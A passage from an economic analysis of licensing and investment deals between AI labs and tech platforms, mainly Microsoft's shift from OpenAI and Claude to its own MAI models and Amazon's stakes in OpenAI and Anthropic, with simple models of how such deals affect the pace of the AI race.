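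Microsoft gains when the race speeds up. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox. Foley reports that earlier in the year OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. A licensee that also sells computing to the lab has little commercial reason to want the lab to slow down.

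### Strategy or contract

In April 2025, while the contract still kept Microsoft from building frontier models, Suleyman argued that it was cheaper to build models three or six months after the leading labs. He called this approach "off-frontier", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI boss confirms development of "off-frontier" AI models*. It would let Microsoft concentrate on particular uses and avoid paying to duplicate the best model in the world. Microsoft owned many Nvidia chips at the time but was not using them to develop state-of-the-art models, as OODA Loop's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* notes. Suleyman also said that Microsoft had to become self-sufficient in AI in the long term.

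These remarks are weak evidence that Microsoft chose to hold back, because Suleyman could not have announced a frontier programme even if he had wanted to. His actions after the contract changed are better evidence. Nine days after the October announcement, he launched a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", his term for very advanced AI that stays in the service of people. He told Business Insider that Microsoft had to train frontier models of all sizes. The article, which Briefly reposted, called the old contract "a big reason" for the earlier, narrower strategy. The speed of the change makes it unlikely that Microsoft had been waiting only to save money.

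But Microsoft entered the contract voluntarily. Nadella testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to its willingness to invest, and Microsoft lacked the capacity to both supply OpenAI and run a comparable programme of its own. Even once Microsoft was free to build the largest model it could, its first flagship was medium-sized, and Suleyman promoted it largely on cost. Most likely, cost led Microsoft into the contract, the contract then prevented it from reversing that decision, and cost still influences what it builds.

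Whether a platform stays out of the race by choice or by contract matters to the labs it might compete with. A company can change its strategy at any time, but a contractual ban running to 2030 looks like the kind of firm commitment that should slow rivals down in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Yet OpenAI agreed to drop this ban about five years early, when it needed something from Microsoft, and the other labs had no say in the negotiation.

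### Is it cheaper to stay a few months behind?

Falling prices support part of Suleyman's argument. The OECD measured a drop of nearly 80% in 27 months for a given quality, which works out to about 30% every six months.

At that rate, an answer that costs 10 cents today will cost about 7 cents in six months and 4.9 cents in a year. Waiting six months saves about 3 cents per answer, and waiting another six saves only about 2.1 more, while the product falls further out of date.

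However, these are prices for using a model, while Suleyman was also talking about the cost of developing one. A licensee gets the lower prices without training a model. Falling prices are therefore a good reason to use older models for some tasks, but a weaker reason to build a model that is six months behind.

A company that builds models behind the frontier also competes with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Semafor notes that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek have made free models by distilling those of American labs. If a platform spends heavily to train a model that is some months behind the leaders, the result may be little better than a model it could have downloaded for free.

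Microsoft may still have good reasons to build its own models, such as control over the training data, a better fit with its software, or independence from Chinese developers. But a firm could pursue these benefits by owning a model, however far that model is from the frontier. Waiting is cheaper for a company that only needs to use AI, while one that wants to sell its own models has to offer something the free ones do not.

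A lag can also reduce sales, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models no more than six months old. Microsoft had a similar problem with its office software, where even access to OpenAI's best models was not enough.

### Adding Claude to Copilot

Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that it was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel or PowerPoint, according to Parekh (2026), *Microsoft’s Copilot evolving to ‘a Costco of AI’*, which summarises reporting by The Information. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed paying Anthropic for its models. Lamanna said this was "heresy" at the time because Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. Microsoft's commercial chief objected to the price. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Claude was better at the mathematics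 in Excel and made better-looking presentations.

Microsoft added Claude to Copilot in September 2025, a month before it renegotiated with OpenAI. Lamanna also argued that relying on a single lab, which he called "model monogamy", would tie Copilot too closely to the tendencies of that lab's models.

In the earlier pricing example, the best lab could charge only for its lead over the runner-up. Microsoft agreed to pay Anthropic even though it already had OpenAI's models without a licence fee, so Claude's advantage on some office tasks must have been worth a good deal to it.

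The Information first reported that Microsoft was on pace to spend nearly $500 million a year on Anthropic's models for its products. Parekh writes that by October 2026 the figure was more than $2 billion a year, about twice what Apple reportedly pays Google for Gemini. Apple and Microsoft both had several labs to choose from, but Microsoft pays for use rather than for a single custom model, and Copilot's corporate users have more than doubled since the start of 2026, to over 30 million.

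Microsoft now shifts work among labs continually. Its software includes a router, a small AI system that sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well enough. When OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's during 2026, Lamanna had Copilot rely more on OpenAI for long tasks. In another feature, Claude checks the output of OpenAI's models, so both labs get business from the same task.

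Microsoft's router works more like a prize that contestants share in proportion to their performance than like Apple's choice of a single supplier. A lab can gain or lose work within weeks of a new release. In that respect labs are under more pressure, because they never get the quiet period that follows the signing of a long contract. But a lab can also win work by making an adequate model cheaper. OpenAI has an unusual advantage here, because Microsoft has a financial reason to prefer its models once they come close to Claude's.

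### The seven models of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Microsoft released seven of its own models under the name MAI (Microsoft AI), covering reasoning, coding, images, speech and transcription. Suleyman (2026) said in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that the company had built every part of the system itself and had not distilled other labs' models. By contrast, Microsoft's earlier Phi models had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI.

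The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for each token, so running it takes relatively little compute. Microsoft first trained a general model on 30 trillion tokens of mostly human-written text and code. It then made three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and using software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It trained them by trial and error, rewarding correct solutions, working code and sound judgement. Finally, Microsoft distilled the three into one model and trained it further to be safe without refusing too many harmless requests.

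Microsoft's own tests gave mixed results. MAI-Thinking-1 drew level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the scores were:

| Model | AIME 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.8% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.6% |
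| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.1% |

Scores this close to 100% are weak evidence of how the models would do on harder problems. MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's flagship model, did worse than competing models on graduate-level science and some coding tests. The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models* concludes that it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by a wide margin and was roughly on par with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model that anyone could download for free.

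Microsoft also reported that people preferred its model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a blind comparison across 1,276 tasks, which it ran with Surge, one of its partners. Nobody had published an independent evaluation when DeepLearning.AI's summary appeared, so the main evidence came from Microsoft, which sells the model.

Suleyman said Microsoft had "closed an enormous gap in six months" but admitted that Anthropic had released two better models since Opus 4.6 and was several months ahead, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*. So even after winning the right to compete at the frontier, Microsoft was about as far behind it as he had recommended in 2025. Six months is also a generous count, because Suleyman and several colleagues had been at Microsoft for more than two years, and the company had been working towards self-sufficiency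 for about a year before the contract changed.

It is hard to tell how much Microsoft learned from OpenAI. It had rights to the lab's know-how, staff inside the lab, and years of experience building OpenAI's supercomputers. Yet OpenAI reportedly shared its methods selectively, and Microsoft's teams struggled to understand how it had trained models to reason step by step. Microsoft also recruited researchers from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Any of these could have helped Microsoft build its own models, even if, as it claims, it did not distil other labs' models.

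Microsoft's access to users was probably as important as its access to OpenAI. Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft trains its models on records of how people use its software tools. Before the June launch, the company told employees in some divisions that they would lose access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and should use Microsoft's Copilot instead. People familiar with the decision said the aim was partly to save money and partly to improve Microsoft's own product. A platform can therefore license models while learning from its customers which tasks matter and how people do them.

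### Replacing the suppliers

In June, Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft paid Anthropic a lot of money and that "our goal is to reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". The following month, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's models were handling tens of thousands of prompts in Excel and Outlook that had previously gone to other companies' models. Wheatley (2026) writes in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* that this was still a small fraction of the total. The Decoder reports the figure as weekly. Copilot handles many millions of prompts, and even 90,000 a week would be less than 1% of 10 million.

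According to Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, Microsoft then trained the small coding model from June further on Excel tasks until it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common ones. Millions of developers had used the coding version since June. In PowerPoint, an MAI image model cut computing costs by up to 84% compared with OpenAI's. *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot* reports that Nadella named Copilot Chat and PowerPoint as the next products to move more work to Microsoft's models.

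Customers may not share in the savings. The Decoder warns that they could pay the same subscription price for weaker AI, and that Microsoft might charge extra for models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Because Microsoft controls which model answers by default, it can move ordinary work to its own model without convincing users that it is better. The search experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that many users would not switch back.

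On November 17, 2026, Microsoft released another seven models and again emphasised price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price, and 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price. These are the seller's own comparisons, and a small difference in benchmark scores can matter to customers. If one model completes 50 difficult tasks and another completes 48, the second has 96% of the performance, but the two missing tasks may be the ones a customer most needs. Microsoft's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its reasoning model that month, so its newest work seems to be mainly on cheaper, specialised models.

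Microsoft's reported spending on Claude rose about fourfold between the first report and October 2026, despite its effort to replace Anthropic. This is probably because Copilot grew much faster than Microsoft could shift its work away from Claude. Spending might have been higher without the MAI models, but no public information shows by how much.

Microsoft's choice of target follows from its contracts. It has cheap access to OpenAI's models through 2032 and no similar arrangement with Anthropic, as The Next Web points out. Its 27% stake in OpenAI also weakens its incentive to beat that company. Suppose leading a market is worth 100. Microsoft would get 100 if it led and 27 through its stake if OpenAI led, so its incentive to preempt OpenAI is 73. Against a lab in which it owned nothing, the incentive would be 100. OpenAI also shares revenue with Microsoft and buys its cloud services, which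 widens the difference. A licence combined with a stake can therefore reduce rivalry between a platform and a lab while leaving the platform free to compete hard with everyone else.

### How a lab might respond to a licensee that will build later

For years, OpenAI's contract kept Microsoft from competing at the frontier, though Microsoft had the money to do so. But the contract only delayed its entry, and by then Microsoft had customers, computing capacity and experience with other labs' models. A lab that expects its licensee to become a competitor when it signs a licence can protect itself in several ways, though each has a weakness.

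A lab that licenses its model to a platform can forbid the platform to do its own research. OpenAI did this, but later needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and gave up the ban, among other things, to get it. Such a ban lasts only until the lab needs something from the platform. It may also make the platform more determined to leave, since a company that cannot prepare a replacement is in trouble if the licence ends.

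A lab can also withhold know-how from its licensee. OpenAI's selective sharing seems to have slowed Microsoft, but Suleyman complained for weeks that OpenAI was breaking its obligations, and Microsoft could also hire people who understood the methods. Secrecy is more likely to delay a well-funded follower than to stop it, and it can damage the relationship the lab depends on for income.

The less a lab charges, the less a platform gains by building its own models. Suppose an in-house programme costs $1.5 billion a year and can do half the work that the platform now buys from a lab. If the lab charges $2 billion a year for all the work, the programme saves only $1 billion and loses money. If the lab charges $4 billion, the programme saves $2 billion and pays for itself. The lab can therefore discourage the programme by charging less than $3 billion. Suleyman's complaint that Anthropic was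 "extremely expensive" suggests that price influenced Microsoft.

Price cannot fully explain this, because Microsoft also built models for work that OpenAI's models could do for no licence fee. Another reason, which Suleyman gave in his July article, is that a company has to assume any model it depends on could disappear through a security incident, a disagreement or a political decision, so every model should be replaceable. Microsoft's cheap licence from OpenAI also ends in 2032, and Suleyman expected building a full frontier programme to take several years. A platform may therefore continue its own research even when it has a free licence, if it doubts that the licence will last.

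The lab might instead take more of its reward early. OpenAI received $13 billion and the use of supercomputers when few others would have provided them. By the time Microsoft had its own reasoning model, OpenAI had a large business and could sell through other clouds. Even if Microsoft someday replaces every OpenAI model in its products, the deal may have been good for OpenAI. Early payment has a drawback for the race, though, because the lab can use it to develop models faster.

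The last response, staying ahead, is the most likely to intensify the race. A follower's models first take over routine work, where slightly older capability is good enough, so the lab can charge a high price only for what the follower cannot yet do. Suppose the follower matches each new model six months after its release. A lab that releases a major model once a year can then charge a premium for only half the year, while a lab that releases one every six months can charge it all year. If the follower's lag shrinks to three months, the lab releasing every six months can charge a premium only half the time, unless it starts releasing every three months.

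Real releases vary in size, and a lab that hurries may produce smaller improvements that earn less. It can also escape some of the pressure by selling directly to customers who do not use Microsoft's software. But a lab that tries to keep its premium by releasing more often has less time to test each model, even if its follower never reaches the frontier.

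## Amazon, 2023 to 2026: investing in the labs it licenses from

Amazon has invested tens of billions of dollars in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for many of the same customers. It also rents computing capacity to both labs, sells access to their models through its cloud, uses outside models in its own products and trains models itself.

A lab can spend a licence fee as it likes, but much of what Amazon invests in a lab comes back to Amazon as payment for cloud computing. In a hypothetical deal, Amazon buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab promises to spend $8 billion on Amazon's cloud. Amazon gets shares and a large cloud customer, and the lab gets mostly computing capacity. The lab keeps that capacity even if Amazon later picks another lab's model for its products.

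### What Amazon invested and what the labs promised

Amazon made its first agreement with Anthropic in September 2023. Anthropic named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its primary cloud provider, as Amazon described it. Anthropic also committed to spending $4 billion on AWS over five years, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition regulators. The main terms since then are:

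| Date | Lab | Amazon's investment | The lab's commitment to AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | $4 billion | $4 billion over five years |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | $4 billion | AWS becomes its primary training partner |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | None | $38 billion over several years |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | $15 billion, then $35 billion on conditions | Another $100 billion over eight years |
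| April 2026 | Anthropic | $5 billion, then up to $20 billion | More than $100 billion over ten years |

Chips are a large part of these deals. Since 2024 Anthropic has trained models on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, designed as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's. Anthropic also helps Amazon develop later versions, which Amazon can rent to other customers. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips and had secured up to five gigawatts of new capacity (a large nuclear power plant produces about one gigawatt). OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027.

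In return for its spending, OpenAI gained a new sales channel when Amazon became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing teams of AI agents. The companies also agreed to build a service on AWS that lets agents remember earlier work. GeekWire reported that they had signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2023, four months before Amazon first invested in Anthropic, but that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft restricted such deals until October 2025.

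#### The conditions on the $35 billion

Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of OpenAI shares at any time, but had to buy them if OpenAI prepared to list on the stock market or reached a milestone that Amazon redacted from its public filing. The commitment would have lapsed at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies' collaboration agreement ended.

Some observers guessed that the milestone was AGI. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested it was not, telling CNBC that the company was not making new deals that end when it reaches AGI. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026), Amazon paid the last of the money by about the end of July 2026, although OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not disclose which milestones had triggered the payment.

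A milestone payment can encourage a lab to hurry even without a rival. If OpenAI had to reach a certain level of capability to get the $35 billion, it had a strong reason to do so soon. The effect on research would have been much weaker if the milestone concerned sales or the use of Amazon's chips. The redacted milestone may therefore matter more for the race than any term the companies announced.

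#### The totals so far

Amazon has invested $50 billion in OpenAI, as part of a $110 billion round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Amazon's share is therefore about 6%, or slightly less if other investors joined later.

The Anthropic total is less certain. Amazon bought $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. That figure presumably includes the $5 billion from April. Adding the earlier $8 billion brings Amazon's investment in Anthropic to $18 billion by the end of June, and its investment in the two labs to at least $68 billion.

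Amazon has already made large paper gains on its Anthropic shares. In the second quarter of 2026 it recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from those shares. This was almost twice the operating profit of all its businesses combined.

### What the FTC found

The FTC's staff report is the best official account of such agreements. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents that the FTC ordered the five companies to provide in 2024. The staff often withheld company names to protect trade secrets, so readers cannot tell whether many of the terms apply to Amazon.

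In more than one partnership, the cloud company owns shares in the lab and also receives part of its revenue. According to press reports cited by the FTC, this includes revenue from the lab's direct sales to its own customers. An investor with such a right profits when the lab wins business anywhere, even from the investor's competitors.

Some agreements also restrict how a lab sells its models. At least one lab effectively could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or reserve a substantially better model for customers who bought directly. The cloud company therefore gets each advance as soon as anyone else does, without having to bid for it.

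The FTC calls the money that comes back to the investor "circular spending". One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. According to another document, the risk seemed small because the cloud company could rent the equipment to someone else or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

#### A substitute for building, or preparation for it

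The investors also get access to the labs' models and methods. In some cases, engineers from one company work inside the other. At least one cloud company planned to distil its partner's models.

Two internal documents address whether a stake in a lab replaces a platform's own research. In one, executives agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when their company had already invested in a lab. In the other, a cloud company described its partnerships as "a bridge until our own model" was competitive. Investment seems to have discouraged in-house research in the first case, much as a licence does in Gallini's model, and to have helped the company prepare to compete in the second. The two documents could come from the same company at different times.

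#### Concerns and replies

The staff raised three concerns. A cloud company might keep scarce computing capacity or skilled staff from labs in which it has no stake. Spending commitments and specialised chips might make it hard for a lab to change clouds. And a cloud company might use what it learns about a partner's technology and customers to compete with that partner. As evidence of scarce computing capacity, the report quotes a cloud company writing in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups needing short bursts of computing.

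Before the FTC staff report came out, one cloud company had said publicly that its investment and the lab's cloud commitment were separate decisions made by separate teams. The staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked. Amazon's later contract with OpenAI did link them, because ending the collaboration agreement would also have ended Amazon's obligation to invest.

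Anthropic's later experience partly eases the worry about lock-in. It sells Claude on all three of the largest clouds and runs its workloads on several kinds of chip. But it has promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, which leaves it less free than a customer who pays month by month.

In the report, FTC staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law, and they wrote that they had not done a formal economic analysis. FTC Commissioner Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed with only part of the report, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him.

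### Claude in Alexa+ and on Amazon's cloud

By August 2024 Amazon had turned to Claude for a planned overhaul of Alexa, its voice assistant, according to a Reuters report that the FTC cites. Amazon announced the new version, Alexa+, in February 2025 and said it used several models, including Claude and Amazon's own Nova family. Software chooses a model for each request, and the user hears every answer as Alexa's.

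Alexa+ therefore combines a white-label licence with multi-sourcing. Amazon can send Nova the requests it handles well and Claude the harder ones, so Anthropic gets work only where its model is worth the extra cost. The companies have not published what Amazon pays to use Claude in Alexa+.

OpenAI could become another supplier. Under the February 2026 agreement, it will help develop custom models for Amazon's consumer products, though the companies did not mention Alexa. Amazon's shares in OpenAI give it little reason to favour that lab. If Amazon paid OpenAI $1 billion in fees, its 6% stake would entitle it to at most $60 million of the resulting profit. A better or cheaper model from another company could easily be worth more than that.

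Reselling models is a much larger business for Amazon. Amazon (2026) reported with its third-quarter results that the number of tokens processed on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers many companies' models, grew nearly 17-fold in a year. Chief executive Andy Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two to three years, with most companies using several, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！* (2026), a Chinese summary of his October call with investors. If Jassy is right, Amazon will have something to sell no matter which lab is ahead.

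### Ergo

On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and long office tasks. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time. It costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026).

Amazon (2026) published Ergo's scores on twelve tests beside those of other models. Six of them show how it compares with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5:

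| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own software tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's own very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 31.5 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 70.0 | 69.5 |

Ergo was slightly ahead on two of the twelve tests and behind on the other ten, often by a wide margin. Amazon considers its own tasks the most objective measure because it kept them out of the training data. But the tasks come from Amazon's businesses, so they may suit Ergo better than another company's work would.

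On Amazon's software tasks, Ergo cost about a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon puts Ergo's average at $1.41 per task, which implies roughly $14 for Opus. Counting failed attempts, each completed task costs about $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus. If customers could tell when Ergo had failed, they could try it first and send only the failures to Opus. That would cost about $6.30 per task and reduce the number of tasks sent to Opus by nearly two-thirds.

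#### What Ergo does for Amazon's bargaining position

Ergo strengthens Amazon's position mainly for routine work. If Anthropic raised its prices, Amazon could move more of the simpler requests in its own products to Ergo. Amazon already had alternatives for those requests, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 58.6 on the same software tasks at $1.58 per task. Ergo is only somewhat better and cheaper than Kimi, but Amazon can also offer it to customers who will not use a Chinese model.

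For difficult work, OpenAI limits Anthropic's price far more than Ergo does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8 on the software tasks, much closer to Opus's score than Ergo's was. By the logic of the earlier pricing example, Amazon's access to two leading labs is probably worth more in negotiations than its own model.

Ergo may matter more if an agreement breaks down. Matt Wood, AWS's AI and technology chief, told Fried that Ergo was the first product of a model "production line" that Amazon had started building about 11 months earlier, shortly before it agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon plans more models. It therefore builds its own models as well as licensing others, although its best model trails those it resells.

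Amazon can also afford to give a model away, because it earns money when customers run the model on its cloud. Customers use more computing when models are cheaper. A lab that depends on selling its model doesn't have that income.

### Money that arrives whoever wins

Amazon's investments pay for computing at two labs whether or not either wins a place in Alexa, whereas Apple's fee for Gemini went only to the lab Apple picked. The investments don't raise the reward for being ahead, so in the simple contest model they have no effect if the labs can already afford all the research they want to do.

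The investments increase spending if the labs can't raise as much as they want to spend. With three equal labs and a prize of $40 billion, each lab wants to spend $8.9 billion. If each can raise only $6 billion, total spending is $18 billion. An investor who gives each lab another $2 billion raises the total to $24 billion, although the prize is the same. Once every lab has $8.9 billion, more money doesn't increase spending.

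Cheaper computing speeds up the race even when labs have enough money. The FTC found that some labs got much larger discounts from their investors than cloud companies advertise, though other big customers may negotiate similar discounts. In the contest model, a 20% discount leaves each lab's spending unchanged, but the same money buys 25% more computing.

A shortage of computing capacity probably limited Anthropic. When it announced the April 2026 agreement, it said that growing demand was straining its infrastructure and making its service less reliable at busy times. Part of the new capacity will serve customers rather than train models, but a lab that needs more capacity for both can use the addition for either.

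It is harder to say how much of this money the labs would have found elsewhere. By 2026 investors were competing to fund them. The Japanese investor SoftBank and Nvidia each put $30 billion into OpenAI in the same round as Amazon, and Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of more than $30 billion. In 2023 Anthropic was far smaller, and few investors could also provide large numbers of chips. Amazon's first $4 billion may have had more effect, by keeping an additional lab in the race, than its much larger later investments had by speeding the race up.

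### Owning parts of two rivals

Economists call it common ownership when one investor owns parts of two competitors. If one competitor gains at the other's expense, that investor benefits less than it would if it owned part of only the winner. Suppose Amazon owned 15% of Anthropic, an invented figure, and 6% of OpenAI. If $10 billion of profit moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon would gain $1.5 billion through its Anthropic stake and lose $0.6 billion through its OpenAI stake, a net gain of $0.9 billion. Without the OpenAI stake, it would gain the full $1.5 billion.

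The usual argument is that managers who serve such shareholders will compete less hard. In the contest with three labs and a prize of $40 billion, suppose two of the labs value each dollar of the other's profit at 20 cents. Those two would each cut their spending from $8.9 billion to $7.8 billion. The third would raise its spending to $9.4 billion because its rivals were spending less. Total spending would fall from $26.7 billion to $25 billion.

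Amazon probably cannot produce even that modest effect through its shares. Its recent Anthropic shares carry no votes, and after the 2024 investment it had no seat on Anthropic's board, according to *AI Power Couple Recommits*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's managers gain nothing when OpenAI does well, and the published terms do not require them to consider Amazon's other investments.

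Amazon controls how it allocates spare computing capacity, and Jassy says customers take new AI chips almost as fast as Amazon installs them. Within the limits of its contracts, Amazon could slow a lab by making it wait for capacity. But Amazon is also the labs' supplier, so it has a reason to want them to race.

If each lab spent an extra $1 billion on AWS to overtake the other and neither succeeded, Amazon would earn $780 million at AWS's operating margin of 39% in the third quarter of 2026. The labs' owners would lose $2 billion. With the stakes assumed above, Amazon's share of that loss would be $210 million, leaving it with a net gain of $570 million. Discounts reduce that gain, but Amazon would still benefit as long as its margin on these sales exceeded about 11%.

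The argument for restraint applies better to Google, which owns non-voting shares in Anthropic and decides how hard Gemini competes. Like Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, the shares give Google somewhat less reason to beat Anthropic. Google also sells computing power to Anthropic.

Most evidence on common ownership comes from other industries, and economists disagree about it. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, estimated that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3% to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone later reanalysed the airline data and attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares, not to who owned them. Neither result is much evidence of how common ownership affects research. In a 2019 model by Ángel López and Xavier Vives, common ownership can even increase investment in research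 when much of the benefit of one firm's research reaches its rivals, because a shared owner profits from that benefit too.

There is only circumstantial evidence on whether sharing an investor slows AI labs down. Between its July and October 2026 earnings reports, Amazon added four general-purpose models from OpenAI and four from Anthropic to Bedrock. Both labs were still releasing models quickly after Amazon invested in them, but nobody can observe how fast they would have moved without a shared investor.

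## What the deals have in common, where they differ, and whether the labs changed pace

A deal's effect on the race depends on who pays, whether the contract is exclusive, how easily the platform can switch, whether it may build its own model, and what other labs do next. In early December 2026 the answers for the main deals were:

| Deal | Who pays whom | Exclusive? | Can the platform switch? | May it build its own? | What other labs did next |
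|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search on Apple devices | Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year | Not since a 2025 judgment | Yearly, but few rivals could pay as much | Yes, but it could lose the payments | Invested less, a court found |
| Gemini on Samsung phones | Google pays Samsung | No | Once a year | No known ban | Perplexity won a place beside Gemini |
| ChatGPT in Siri | No cash, but Apple keeps a share of subscriptions | No, though no rival joined for over a year | Easily | Yes | xAI sued |
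| Gemini behind Siri | Apple pays Google about $1 billion a year | Reportedly not | With difficulty | Yes, and it may distil Gemini | OpenAI kept developing devices, and Anthropic kept Apple as a customer |
| OpenAI's models at Microsoft | Microsoft invested $13 billion, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue | Until April 2026 | Easily, for most tasks | Since October 2025 | Anthropic won work in Copilot |
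| Claude in Microsoft's Copilot | Microsoft pays Anthropic over $2 billion a year | No | Within weeks | Yes | OpenAI caught up and won back some work |
| Claude and OpenAI's models at Amazon | Amazon invested at least $68 billion, and the labs buy its cloud services | No | Request by request in Alexa+ | Yes | No clear loser |

### Fewer exclusive contracts and easier switching

Exclusivity has almost disappeared. Apple refused to give it to OpenAI, a judge banned it in Google's contracts, and Microsoft gave it up in a renegotiation. As a result, a lab that comes second loses less than it used to, because it can often sell the same platform something else or win the work back with its next model, but a lab that wins a contract can also lose the work sooner.

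No known term in these deals now stops any of the platforms from doing its own research. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon all train models, though none leads the field. So even Apple forgoes only the most expensive part of the work.

Microsoft and Amazon can switch more easily than Apple because their software already divides tasks among several models, whereas Apple's most capable model is tied to Google's cloud.

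A platform also needs a lab with enough computing capacity to serve it. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had capped Meta's use of Gemini because it could not supply as much as Meta wanted, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). Several other Google customers had the same problem. When capacity is this short, a platform may be unable to find another supplier even if it is free to leave its current one. A lab with spare chips can then win work from a lab with a slightly better model.

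### The fees beside revenue and capital spending

The two largest reported payments for models, Apple's to Google and Microsoft's to Anthropic, are small compared with the sums that labs and platforms already handle. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. The capital spending forecasts below come from Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from the midpoint of each range.

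| | Billions of dollars a year | Apple's $1 billion as a share | Microsoft's $2 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | 50 | 2% | 4% |
| Amazon's capital spending | 220 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Google's capital spending | 195–205 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Microsoft's capital spending | 170 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Meta's capital spending | 135–145 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| The four companies together | 720–740 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

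Microsoft's payments matter more to Anthropic than these figures suggest. Anthropic's annualised sales had passed $30 billion by April, so Microsoft probably provides somewhat less than 7% of its revenue. That is too much for a lab to ignore, but not enough for it to reorganise its research around one customer.

Capital spending is also a poor measure of the race to build more capable models, because it includes warehouses, offices and servers that run ordinary business software. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital spending.

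#### The break-even point

In the contest with four equal firms, a licence worth 5 offset one firm's withdrawal when the four had been spending a total of 30. With four equal firms, the licence always has to be worth a sixth of their combined spending. If four such firms together spent a tenth of the $730 billion, or $73 billion a year, on the race for capability, a licence would have to be worth about $12 billion a year to make up for one of them leaving. Apple's fee is a twelfth of that.

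But Apple never competed on equal terms with the labs. If it would have contributed nothing at the frontier, any payment to the best lab intensifies the race. Three equal labs competing for Apple's fee would together spend at most two-thirds of it, or about $0.7 billion a year, which is less than 0.1% of the four companies' capital spending. The fee alone therefore intensifies the race by too little to matter.

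#### What the fee leaves out

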